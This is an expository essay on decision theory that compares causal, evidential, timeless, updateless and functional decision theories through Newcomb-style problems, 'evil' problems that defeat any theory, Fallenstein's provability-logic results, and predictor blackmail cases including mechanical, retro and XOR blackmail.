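The deeper disagreement is about which agents we should compare. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, a two-boxer, tells Erica, a one-boxer, that taking both boxes would have made her $1,000 richer whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose correctly, and asks why Chloe isn't rich. Chloe could fairly complain that Erica had more money in front of her. Two-boxers did better among people who had a full box, and also among people who had an empty one. Yudkowsky compares people who faced the same rule for filling the box, and among them the one-boxers did better. Chloe treats the contents of the box as part of the circumstances, like the genotype in the vaccine case, while Yudkowsky treats them as part of the result.

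Neither comparison gets the facts wrong, and calling Newcomb's problem fair doesn't settle which one to use. Bales similarly argues in *Richness and rationality* that the argument from the one-boxers' riches does not resolve the debate over CDT.

FDT's advice in other problems also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case. When a theory gives bad advice elsewhere, it is reasonable to dismiss its occasional successes as cases where the problem rewards irrationality. Alphabetical choice gives bad advice almost everywhere, and EDT gives bad advice in the smoking and cosmic ray cases. But FDT agrees with CDT in those cases, so a causal theorist can't dismiss its success in Newcomb's problem on the same grounds, and calling FDT irrational because it one-boxes would assume the point in dispute.

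The causal theorist would have to find another problem in which FDT gives bad advice, and Gibbard and Harper had described one in 1978. They imagined that a million people have played a version of Newcomb's game in which, as in Drescher's, each player sees what is in box B before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of the 10,000 who found a million dollars, only 100 also took the thousand. If the riches of one-boxers show that one-boxing is rational, the other 9,900 were right to leave behind money that they could see and were free to take. Gibbard and Harper thought this absurd and concluded that the argument from riches must be flawed. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky accepts that the 9,900 were right, and objects that Gibbard and Harper are judging the choice by how foolish it seems rather than by how people who make it fare. His objection is consistent with everything else he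 says about fairness, but it will persuade only those who already think that choices should be judged by such results.

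## Can any decision theory do best on every fair problem?

In Gibbard and Harper's game, the people who leave the visible thousand behind may look foolish, but they still end up richer than those who take it. A fair problem in which TDT's followers ended up poorer than everyone else would be more awkward for TDT. In 2012 a LessWrong user called drnickbone described two such problems in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Others soon saw that similar problems can be constructed against any decision theory.

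### Two problems that TDT agents lose

In the first problem, Omega, who always tells the truth, offers an agent the usual two boxes and explains how it filled them. Box A holds $1,000. Before the agent entered the room, Omega simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. Omega doesn't reveal what the simulated agent did.

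A TDT agent knows that she and the simulated agent run the same computation, so they must have made the same choice. She will get $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes only box B, so she takes only box B. Everyone else can follow this reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If box A held $999,000, the TDT agent would still take only box B, and everyone else would get almost twice as much as she did.

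The second problem has ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one box. Omega ran many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box the simulated agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the one with the lowest number.

A TDT agent can't have more than a 10% chance of winning, because the box she is least likely to choose out of ten can't have a probability above 10%. She gets that chance by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, and the money goes into box 1. Everyone else can work this out and take box 1. The TDT agent therefore expects $100,000, while the others are certain of $1,000,000. With a thousand boxes, her chance would fall to one in a thousand, while the others would still be certain to win.

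Both problems appear to be fair. Omega never examines the agent who is choosing, and anyone who takes a given box gets the same amount, whatever her reasons. They even pass the strict test of action-determination, under which the outcome may depend only on what the agent actually does. drnickbone contrasts them with a game in which Omega leaves box B empty for TDT agents, as Yudkowsky's predictor did for Q-agents.

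Some commenters doubted that the first problem makes sense. Omega says that the simulated agent faced the same problem, which includes a statement about an earlier simulation, so the problem seems to require an endless series of nested simulations. But the simulated agent only has to reason about the problem's description, which she can do without running another simulation. Omega can simulate her once, wait for her decision and then fill the boxes. To avoid lying to her, Omega could add that whoever hears the announcement may herself be the simulation.

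Another commenter objected that the agents don't have the same information. An EDT agent can be sure that she isn't the simulated agent, but a TDT agent can't, because of the theory she follows rather than anything she chooses. That is a good reason to feel that the problem is unfair to the TDT agent, but it is irrelevant under Yudkowsky's definition of fairness, which covers only what determines the payoffs.

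### Telling oneself apart from the simulation

drnickbone's follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, considers how a TDT agent might do better. In the first problem, she could look for evidence that she isn't the simulated agent, take both boxes if she can prove it, and otherwise take only box B. Omega could make this easy by showing her the complete program of the simulated agent, including its memories and beliefs, along with her own.

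Even a trivial difference would be enough. Suppose two TDT programs are identical except for a comment, which contains the name Alice in one and Bob in the other. Omega simulates Alice and reveals her program. Alice can't tell whether she is the simulation, so she one-boxes. Bob can see that Omega simulated a different program and can predict that it one-boxed, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

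But if Omega simulates Bob instead, Bob does worse than everyone else. Every version of TDT has a matching problem that it loses, so the trick doesn't produce a version that does best on all fair problems.

The trick might also make it harder for TDT agents to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. TDT agents cooperate with each other because they know they reason alike. If Bob treats a comment in his program as proof that his choice is separate from Alice's, he may cooperate only with exact copies of himself. Some commenters replied that Bob can treat the two cases differently. When he plays the prisoner's dilemma against Alice, each sees a program that differs from their own only in a comment, so their positions are symmetric and they should choose alike. In Omega's game,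 the simulated Alice was looking at her own program, while Bob is looking at someone else's. The reply is plausible, but drnickbone wanted a formal analysis before relying on it.

Omega can also defeat the trick by picking a program to simulate at random from all possible TDT programs and not revealing which. No TDT agent can then prove that she wasn't the one simulated, so they all one-box, and everyone else collects the extra $1,000.

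drnickbone also considers a TDT agent who refuses to let anyone beat her. She takes both boxes, so the simulated agent did too, and box B is empty for everyone. All agents then get $1,000. She might do this in the hope that TDT agents will eventually outnumber their rivals if they never lose to them. But in this game she gives up $999,000 to stop other people from getting $1,000 more than she does. As a commenter pointed out, this weakens the problem as a criticism of TDT. A TDT agent who cared about her ranking could protect it, and one who cares about money does well to take the million.

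### Hiding from Omega among ten boxes

Randomising is the usual defence against someone who tries to predict you and put the money where you won't look. If Omega simulates each agent and hides a prize in one of the boxes that agent is least likely to take, the agent can choose at random, and no other agent can do better. This defence fails in the ten-box problem because of the rule for ties. If a TDT agent makes all ten boxes equally likely, the rule puts the money in box 1, so every other agent knows where it is. If Omega broke ties at random, everyone would have the same 10% chance.

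*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* contains a cleverer plan. Each TDT agent uses some scrambled feature of her own program to pick 1 or 2 as her favourite number, and always takes the box with that number. If the simulated agent's favourite is 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero probability of being taken, and the money goes into box 2. If it is 2, the money goes into box 1. An agent who doesn't know which program Omega simulated has a 50% chance of winning, and a CDT agent has no better chance.

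The plan fails if Omega reveals the program. An agent who finds that the program is her own can do no better than pick at random, which wins 10% of the time, while everyone else takes box 1. The plan fails more badly if Omega simulates many different TDT agents and looks for the box that they are least likely to take as a group. If they all followed the plan, none would ever take box 3, so the money would be there and none of them would win it. They have to spread their choices evenly over the ten boxes, which gives each agent a 10% chance of winning.

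Small changes in what Omega simulates and reveals can greatly change how often a TDT agent wins. In the comments on the post, drnickbone and a commenter found versions in which the agent's best known strategy wins about 10%, 50%, 91% or almost 100% of the time. TDT agents might also choose one box very slightly less often than the others, by an amount that Omega can detect and CDT agents can't. This would remove the CDT agents' advantage, but it works only against rivals who are worse at calculating than Omega.

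### When a coin decides whom Omega simulates

Omega's rule in these problems mentions TDT, which makes them easy to dismiss, so drnickbone looked for versions with rules that don't single it out. In the simplest, which came out of the discussion of the two posts, Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. As before, box B contains $1,000,000 only if the simulated agent took only box B.

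CDT agents take both boxes, so box B is empty on heads. TDT agents take only box B, so it is full on tails. A TDT agent therefore expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and a CDT agent expects 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Omega treats the two theories the same way, and the CDT agent still expects $1,000 more.

But the TDT agent couldn't do better by copying her. The table shows how the expected payoff of a theory's followers depends on what they do and what the other theory's followers do.

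| | Followers of the other theory one-box | Followers of the other theory two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Two-box | $501,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is better by $499,000 in both columns, because when the followers of either theory one-box, they give up $1,000 each but raise everyone's chance of finding a full box by 50 percentage points. CDT agents benefit from the TDT agents' one-boxing while two-boxing themselves. This puts them $1,000 ahead of the TDT agents, but they each lose $499,000 by following a two-boxing policy.

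The problem doesn't need the coin, because Omega could instead draw the simulated agent from a large population that follows many different theories. If Omega drew a TDT agent with probability *p*, a TDT agent who one-boxes gives up $1,000 and raises the chance that the box is full by *p*. She should one-box if *p* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so *p* only has to exceed 0.1%. CDT agents will still get $1,000 more than she does.

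drnickbone's last version of the ten-box problem doesn't name a theory either. Omega forecasts which agents will exist in the future, simulates a representative sample of them and puts the money in the box they are least likely to take. If TDT agents eventually take over, nearly all of the sample will follow TDT, and TDT agents living today will lose to their CDT rivals *because* their theory is going to be so successful. One commenter observed that Omega could just as well simulate whatever theory is best by some standard and put the money where its followers won't look. To lose such a game might even be a good sign.

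### A recipe that works against any theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a two-box version of the argument. X can be any decision theory. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this and may take one box.

If followers of X must take the transparent box, they get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If they must take the opaque box, they get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If they may take either, the opaque box is empty, so someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of X and better than some. In each case, a rival theory gives better results. Adding a clause to X about this problem doesn't help, because the amended theory is a new theory with a problem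 of its own. If X's recommendation depends on the agent's prior beliefs, whoever sets up the boxes can take those beliefs into account too.

The person who fills the box here only needs to work out what X permits, so nobody has to predict the agent. Skalse also points out that the boxes have the same contents whoever comes to choose, so the loser can't make Rachel's excuse that the winner had more money in front of her.

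When X is FDT, an FDT agent sees that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended it, so she takes the transparent one. She can then infer that the opaque box holds $2,000, but she still leaves it behind, for much the same reason that she would leave a visible $1,000 behind in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem.

One could reply that followers of X and their rivals face different problems. They see the same boxes and hear the same rules, but if they know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about what the opaque box is likely to contain given each choice. Skalse thinks this reply may well work. But in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent and an EDT agent who know their own theories can predict their own choices and so infer what is in box B. If a difference in beliefs makes for a different problem, they face different problems too, and nobody can use their winnings to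 compare CDT with EDT. Anyone who wants to keep the argument that one-boxers end up richer should therefore be reluctant to make this reply.

### Agents and problems as programs

Terms like "decision theory" and "the same problem" are vague, which leaves some doubt about what these arguments prove. In November 2014, Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the logical foundations of decision theory, gave a version with exact definitions.

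Fallenstein treats both the agent and the world as computer programs. In Newcomb's problem, the world's program runs the agent's program once to predict its choice and fill the boxes, then again to get the actual choice and pay out. The agent's program can contain a description of the world's program but can't simply run it, because the world's program would run the agent's program in turn and neither would ever finish. The agent therefore has to look for proofs about what the world's program will do. In the basic version, these proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

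Fallenstein then reduces the programs to statements in provability logic, the logic of sentences such as "it is provable that P". An agent's statements describe which action it takes, and a problem's statements describe which outcome follows, with outcomes ranked from best to worst. A decision theory may refer to the world only in statements about what is provable. Given this restriction, a theorem about self-reference guarantees that each theory takes exactly one action in each problem and gets exactly one outcome, even though the theory and the problem refer to each other, so endless simulations are no longer a concern.

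Extensionality is the formal counterpart of fairness. A problem is *extensional* if any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome, and *provably* extensional if this is provable in the logic.

For any theory T, Fallenstein builds what is known as T's "evil" problem. An agent who acts as T would act in this same problem gets the second-best outcome, and an agent who does anything else gets the best one. T's followers therefore always do worse than an agent built simply to take a different action. The problem is extensional because the outcome depends on nothing about the actual agent except her action.

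No theory in this framework does best on every fair problem, and the proof doesn't depend on any feature specific to TDT or UDT. Fallenstein's agents don't randomise, and a commenter wondered whether an agent could escape this result by randomising out of Omega's sight. drnickbone's earlier ten-box problem already covers that case, because Omega only needs to predict how likely the agent is to take each box, not which one she will take.

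### When the right axioms make an agent optimal

Fallenstein published a more encouraging theorem the next day. It concerns modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory that Vladimir Slepnev had designed for this framework. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and goes through its actions in order, looking for a proof of "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds none, it tries the second-best outcome, and so on. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, or a default action if it never finds one. The agent is an idealisation, because it can always tell whether a proof exists, and no real computer can do that in general.

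By the theorem, for every provably extensional problem, there is some true statement that makes modal UDT optimal on that problem when added to modal UDT's axioms. Optimal means that no agent of any kind could get a better outcome.

In an extensional problem, each action leads to a single outcome, whoever takes it, so one can list the actions and their outcomes in a table. Fallenstein adds this table to the axioms as a statement. Every agent gets the outcome listed beside its action, so no agent can do better than the best outcome in the table. If action 3 leads to that outcome, modal UDT can use the table to prove that if it takes action 3, it will get the best outcome. Its search therefore ends with action 3 at the latest.

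The proof must also show that a misleading result can't make the agent stop earlier. Suppose the agent proved that action 1 leads to an outcome better than the best one possible. It would then take action 1, and since its axioms are all true, what it proved would be true and it would get that outcome. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. If an earlier action leads to the same best outcome as action 3, the agent may take the earlier one instead without losing anything.

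In this theorem, the new axiom gives the agent the payoff of every action, which is as much help as Yudkowsky's Gloria gets. Evil problems show why an agent can't always know these payoffs. If T's followers knew the payoff table for T's evil problem and acted on it, they would take the action that pays best. But the problem pays best for the action T's followers don't take, so the table would be wrong. Modal UDT can use the table for its old evil problem only because the extra axiom makes it a slightly different agent, which has an evil problem of its own.

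Fallenstein and a colleague later found that the agent can replace the special axiom for each problem with a sufficiently strong statement that its axioms are consistent, since such statements eventually settle every question this logic can express. This gives an endless series of stronger and stronger versions of modal UDT. Every provably extensional problem has a version that does perfectly on it, but no single version does perfectly on all of them.

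The theorem doesn't cover problems in which the payoff depends on what can be proved about the agent, although Arbital counts some of these as fair. Fallenstein describes one with two actions. Action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless it can be proved in arithmetic that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives the worst. An agent that simply took action 1 would get the best outcome. Modal UDT, using only the standard axioms, takes action 2. It can prove that if it took action 1, there would be a proof that it doesn't, so it concludes that action 1 would lead to the worst outcome. This failure is more worrying than the evil problems, because the payoff rule treats all agents alike and isn't built around the choices of one theory. Modal UDT fails because its method for working out what would happen if it acted differently is flawed. Yudkowsky and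 Soares's FDT has the same gap, since it uses a graph to work this out and nobody knows in general how to draw that graph.

### Losing to someone who thinks for longer

A commenter doubted that evil problems show a flaw in the theories that do badly on them. To benefit from a UDT agent's predicament, a CDT agent must first work out what the UDT agent does, so she has to think for longer. It would not be surprising if someone with eleven years to think did better than someone with ten. On this view, the CDT agent knows something the UDT agent doesn't, but she isn't wiser. It would be fairer to ask how well the UDT agent does once it has been told what the CDT agent chooses.

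Fallenstein turned this suggestion into a stronger theorem. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory whose action and outcome it can prove from its axioms, provided those axioms are true. If the rival takes action 3, for example, anyone else who takes action 3 gets the same outcome. Modal UDT can therefore prove that it would get that outcome too, so it either takes action 3 or finds something at least as good first.

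The same commenter thought of a case in which the extra information doesn't help. Suppose that box B is full only if a UDT agent would take it alone *after learning that the CDT agent takes both*. A UDT agent who learns this still has reason to one-box, and still ends up $1,000 behind. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only if the agent also knows the CDT agent's winnings. If modal UDT could prove that the CDT agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, it would take both too. If the contents of box B depended on that decision, the box would be empty and the CDT agent would get only $1,000, so no true axioms could give modal UDT that proof. The theorem therefore guarantees less than it seems to, because some rivals succeed only if the UDT agent can't learn of their success.

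### Copies of Fiona and appointments with Death

Yudkowsky and Soares were aware of this difficulty when they claimed in 2017 that FDT seems to do best on all fair problems. In a footnote, they imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their model FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, might win. The outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand, so the game is fair by the definition in their main text, but they call it intuitively unfair to Fiona. They think we should compare her score in this game with Carl's score in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl.

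This proposal works well for drnickbone's first problem. The table shows what each agent gets, depending on whom Omega simulated.

| Omega simulated | TDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| A TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| An agent with the same theory as the one choosing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If each agent faces a simulation of her own theory, the game becomes Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and the TDT agent wins by $999,000. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another. It is hard to see how such a method would apply when Omega draws agents from a mixed population, since there is no single theory to replace. Until someone finds a method, anyone who claims that FDT does best on fair problems must rely on intuition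 to exclude the counterexamples.

In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which city the agent will choose and waits for her there. This meets the requirement that each agent should face a prediction of her own behaviour. No theory helps anyone survive, and no agent is singled out so that others can profit by acting differently from her. A fair problem can therefore be unwinnable for everyone, and dying in this one is not evidence against any theory.

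We can still compare agents by how much they spend before they die. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Joyce's 2012 proposal that a causal agent who keeps changing his mind should settle on a belief that makes both cities look equally good. If *q* is the probability that Death is in Damascus, staying seems to be worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, and fleeing seems to be worth *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when *q* is 50.05%. The causal agent then stays with a probability of 50.05% and otherwise flees, using a source of randomness that Death can predict but he can't. He dies in either case, after spending an average of $499.50 that an FDT agent saves by staying at home.

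### Is it a defect to lose?

Every decision theory has an evil problem, so TDT's losing one is not in itself a reason to prefer CDT or EDT. It also follows that no theory can do better than every rival on every fair problem, so an argument that a theory is unsound has to identify some other fault.

One could judge a decision theory by whether its followers would have done better if it had recommended a different choice, rather than by whether some other agent does better. If TDT had recommended taking both boxes in drnickbone's first problem, the simulated agent would have taken both too, and the TDT agent would have got $1,000. In an evil problem, T's followers would get the second-best outcome whatever T recommended. By this standard, TDT makes no mistake in either case. CDT does make one in Newcomb's problem, because its followers would have been rich if it had recommended taking one box.

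The same goes for Yudkowsky's test of whether an agent wishes she had a different decision procedure. drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent who expected these problems would rewrite herself as a CDT agent. A commenter replied that she wouldn't, because the simulated agent would also rewrite itself, take both boxes and leave her with $1,000. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

A causal theorist won't accept this defence. In drnickbone's problem, box B is already full when the TDT agent arrives, and she passes up $1,000. The claim that the box would have been empty if she had taken both assumes that she should imagine the simulated agent's choice changing along with her own, which causal theorists deny. Like Rachel, she insists that she did as well as she could. Defenders of TDT can explain why they accept the TDT agent's excuse and reject Rachel's, but their explanation relies on their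 own account of what would have happened otherwise. They can't settle the matter by comparing winnings, because here the TDT agent ended up with less.

Skalse points out another odd consequence of the view that X's followers are right to take the transparent box. A follower of a rival theory who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 surely isn't making a mistake either. If both agents are right, the rational choice depends on which theory the agent already follows, even though the boxes and the rules are the same. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

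These recipes can make any agent earn less than someone else, but they can't make every agent lose money she could have kept. An agent who is free to leave with what she brought might follow a theory that tells her to leave. If a theory led its followers to hand over money when they could have left, that would be a much more serious objection to it than their earning less than someone else in a game designed around the theory's choices.

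## Why does an updateless agent refuse to pay a blackmailer?

A blackmailer who can predict his victims can take money from followers of CDT and EDT. They would have kept that money if he had expected them to refuse. Updateless theories are supposed to do better, and Yudkowsky writes in his encyclopedia entry that they "resist simple forms of blackmail". Whether an updateless agent resists a particular blackmailer depends on how often his predictions are wrong and how large his demand is compared with the harm he can do.

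### A program that its owner can't stop

Soares and Fallenstein devised the standard case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). A wealthy AI system plays the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code can predict it perfectly. He has written a virus that, once released, will crash the market, costing him and the AI at least $150 million each, unless the AI sends him $100 million within a day. He hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

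Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with smaller sums and call it mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he can't stop it, and it sends her a letter explaining the situation. He predicts her perfectly, and he starts the program only if he expects her to pay when she gets the letter.

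The program rules out a bluff because the harm follows automatically if the victim refuses. An ordinary blackmailer gains nothing by ruining himself after his victim has refused, so she might reasonably doubt that he would do it.

Suppose the letter arrives. A causal agent reasons that the program is already running, so she can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and she pays. An evidential agent, given that she has the letter, compares what she would expect to lose if she learned that she had paid with what she would expect to lose if she learned that she had refused. She gets the same two figures, so she pays too. The blackmailer started the program because he could foresee that either agent would pay.

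If a causal agent heard about the blackmailer before he made his prediction, she would pay up to $1,000 for a way to make a binding promise to refuse, because the promise would cause him to leave her alone. An evidential agent would also buy it, because making the promise would be evidence that he will leave her alone. Without such a promise, both agents pay once they have the letter.

An FDT agent doesn't need the promise. She imagines that her decision procedure, given the letter, outputs "pay". The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. She then imagines that it outputs "refuse". She would lose $1,000,000 if the letter came, but the blackmailer foresees her refusal, so the letter doesn't come and she loses nothing. She would therefore refuse, so the blackmailer never writes to her.

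An agent who would refuse to pay can never receive the letter from a perfect predictor, but what she would do if she received it still matters. Soares explains why in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient". The predictor doesn't know in advance which situations are impossible, so he has to imagine her receiving the letter to find out what she would do. If she would refuse, he learns that this situation can't come about.

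The predictor might run a detailed simulation of the agent. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that the agent then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and that this doubt makes any decision theory's reasoning "more updateless". In mechanical blackmail, the doubt would be enough to lead an evidential agent to refuse. A real refuser never gets a letter, so if she learned that she was going to refuse, she could infer that she was the simulation and that the real agent wouldn't be blackmailed.

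A causal agent who knows she might be the blackmailer's simulation may still pay, even if she cares about the real agent's money as much as her own. If she expects to pay, she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real agent. Refusing would save $1,000 if she is the simulation and cost an extra $999,000 if she is real, so at even odds she pays. If she expects to refuse, she can infer that she is the simulation, and refusing then saves the real agent from ruin. She therefore has reason to do whichever she expects to do. An FDT agent refuses without having to consider whether she is real.

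### What if the blackmailer makes mistakes?

An imperfect predictor will sometimes start the program against a refuser, who then loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always recognises people who would pay, but has a 0.09% chance of mistaking a refuser for one of them. Someone who would pay always loses $1,000, while a refuser loses an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even if the letter has come and she knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. They write that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they must mean 0.11%, which makes the average $1,100.

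Suppose instead that the blackmailer has the same error rate, *e*, for people who would pay and people who would refuse. Someone who would pay gets the letter with probability 1 − *e*, so she expects to lose $1,000 × (1 − *e*). Someone who would refuse gets it with probability *e* and expects to lose $1,000,000 × *e*.

| Blackmailer's error rate | Average loss if she would pay | Average loss if she would refuse | What an FDT agent does |
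|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| 0.05% | $999.50 | $500 | Refuses |
| 0.1% | $999 | $1,000 | Pays |
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 | Pays |
| 10% | $900 | $100,000 | Pays |

Refusing is better only if the blackmailer's predictions are wrong less than about once in a thousand times. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is accurate enough to make an FDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but not accurate enough to make her refuse blackmail. A causal agent who could bind herself before he made his prediction would make the same calculation, so she wouldn't commit to refusing either.

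In general, if the blackmailer demands *d* and threatens damage of *D*, an FDT agent refuses when *e* × *D* is less than (1 − *e*) × *d*, which means that

*e* < *d* / (*d* + *D*).

With the sums in Soares and Fallenstein's story, the limit is 100 / 250, or 40%. Their AI should refuse even if the researcher is wrong a third of the time, because he demands two-thirds of what he threatens to destroy. Refusing a small demand is much harder to justify. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it insane to accept ruin rather than pay $1 to a reliable but fallible blackmailer. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent would also pay if the blackmailer is wrong more than about once in a million times.

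The formula also gives the most that a blackmailer can get from an FDT agent, which falls as he gets better at predicting her. If he can do $1,000,000 of damage and is right 99% of the time, she will pay any demand up to about $10,100. If he is right 99.9% of the time, she will pay at most about $1,000, and if he is never wrong, she won't pay anything.

Whether refusing is better depends on how much less often refusers get letters than people who would pay. If refusers get them with probability *f* and payers with probability *g*, refusing is better when *f*/*g* is less than *d*/*D*, where *d* is the amount demanded and *D* is the damage threatened. A blackmailer who writes to everyone, whatever he expects them to do, makes *f* and *g* equal, so refusing is better only if he demands more than the damage he threatens. The agent doesn't need to know how likely she is to meet a blackmailer.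 If the chance is one in a thousand, both of her expected losses are a thousand times smaller, and the comparison comes out the same.

These calculations all assume that the blackmailer follows a fixed rule of starting the program whenever he predicts payment. But if he is right only 99% of the time, he might not want to follow this rule, since his mistakes cost him $1,000,000 as well. Suppose that nine out of every hundred possible victims would refuse. He collects an average of 91 × 0.99 × $1,000 = $90,090 from the other 91, and his mistakes about the nine cost him an average of 9 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $90,000. If ten refused instead of nine, he would lose money on average.

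A sensible blackmailer would then stop, or write only to people he was surer about. An FDT agent who knew this, and knew that many of his other possible victims reasoned as she did, could have good reason to refuse even at 99% accuracy, because their shared policy would make his scheme unprofitable. The formula leaves out this effect. It also leaves out a blackmailer who deliberately ignores his victims' policies, against whom refusing would achieve nothing.

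### Setting the letter aside

Suppose the blackmailer's error rate is 0.05%, and that a million people would pay him and a million would refuse. Of the payers, 999,500 get letters and lose $1,000 each, for a total of $999.5 million. Only 500 of the refusers get letters, and they lose $1 million each, for a total of $500 million. The refusers therefore lose about half as much as the payers.

However, an agent who updates on receiving a letter considers only people who received one. Among them, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000. Her calculation leaves out the 999,500 refusers who never heard from the blackmailer, and they were the whole reason for refusing.

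An updateless agent still considers the cases where no blackmail letter comes, because she judges her policy by the probabilities she had before the letter came. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to acting as if she can't tell whether she is really seeing the threat or is only a figure in the blackmailer's prediction. They add that an agent loses nothing by choosing policies, since she can always choose the policy of acting as an updating agent would. An agent who updates first can't imitate an updateless agent.

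TDT does update, but a TDT agent could still refuse to pay a blackmailer who predicts her perfectly, because when she imagines refusing, she can also imagine that the letter never came. The same reasoning leads her to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It works only because she doesn't hold the letter's arrival fixed while she compares her options. UDT extends this to all observations, so the agent never holds what she has observed fixed when she compares options.

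Ignoring the letter isn't enough by itself, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a variation they call retro blackmail. The researcher gets the AI's original source code, and the AI then has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows about this chance and takes it into account.

The AI would benefit from rewriting itself to refuse, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code. But a causal agent believes that the researcher's prediction depends on what a copy of the original code would do, and that it can't influence the copy. If the copy wouldn't rewrite itself, the virus will come anyway, and an AI that had bound itself to refuse would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A causal agent that is sure the copy wouldn't rewrite itself will pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten to refuse.

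A version of CDT that chooses policies without updating has the same problem, because it also treats the copy's decision as independent of its own. UDT and FDT treat the two decisions as outputs of one procedure, so an AI using either theory reasons that if it rewrote itself, the copy would too, and the researcher would leave it alone. To refuse in this case, an agent must judge its policy as if the letter had not yet come and also expect the prediction to change with the policy.

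Retro blackmail also bears on a compromise that Soares's correspondent suggests in the MIRI exchange. He allows that FDT may be the best policy to adopt beforehand, but thinks someone who cares about the rest of her own life should follow CDT once the bad news has arrived. Soares replies that a causal agent who can bind herself should at least bind herself now to act like an FDT agent in every problem that begins in the future. If she makes an exception for problems that have already begun, anyone who obtained an earlier copy of her code can exploit that exception. Soares admits that no such argument would move a true causal agent, since CDT is internally consistent. He is addressing people who haven't yet decided which theory is right.

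Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent would not want to switch briefly to CDT when the blackmail letter came. If FDT agents were the sort who switched, blackmailers would foresee it and write to them more often.

### The termite letter

EDT has a weakness of its own, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with a case now known as XOR blackmail ("XOR" means "exactly one of these is true"). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if exactly one of the following holds: she has no termites and will pay when she gets the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains this rule and asks for $1,000. She has now received it.

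An evidential agent pays because she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. But paying doesn't change whether her house has termites. The table shows what happens to each kind of agent.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
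| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Being willing to pay causes people with sound houses to get the letter and lose $1,000 each, without saving anyone from termites. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. If the AI would refuse, it expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000. If it would pay, it expects to lose that plus 0.996 × $100 million, or $100.2 million in all.

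The tickle defence doesn't help, because the evidential agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. Before the letter comes, her willingness to pay is not evidence about termites, and she would agree that refusing is the better policy. The correlation appears only among people who have letters, because of how the predictor chose them. As in mechanical blackmail, she goes wrong by judging her options after updating on the letter.

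A causal agent also updates on the letter, yet refuses. She holds the chance of termites fixed when she imagines paying, so she sees only a loss of $1,000. An FDT agent refuses because a different output would change whether the letter came but not whether she had termites. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking each agent, after she has refused and found termites, what would have happened if she had paid. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. The causal agent answers that she would still have received the letter and would have been $1,000 poorer, so an infallible predictor would have been wrong. Imagining such an error doesn't harm her here, but it leads her to pay in mechanical blackmail, where she imagines that the program would still run if she refused.

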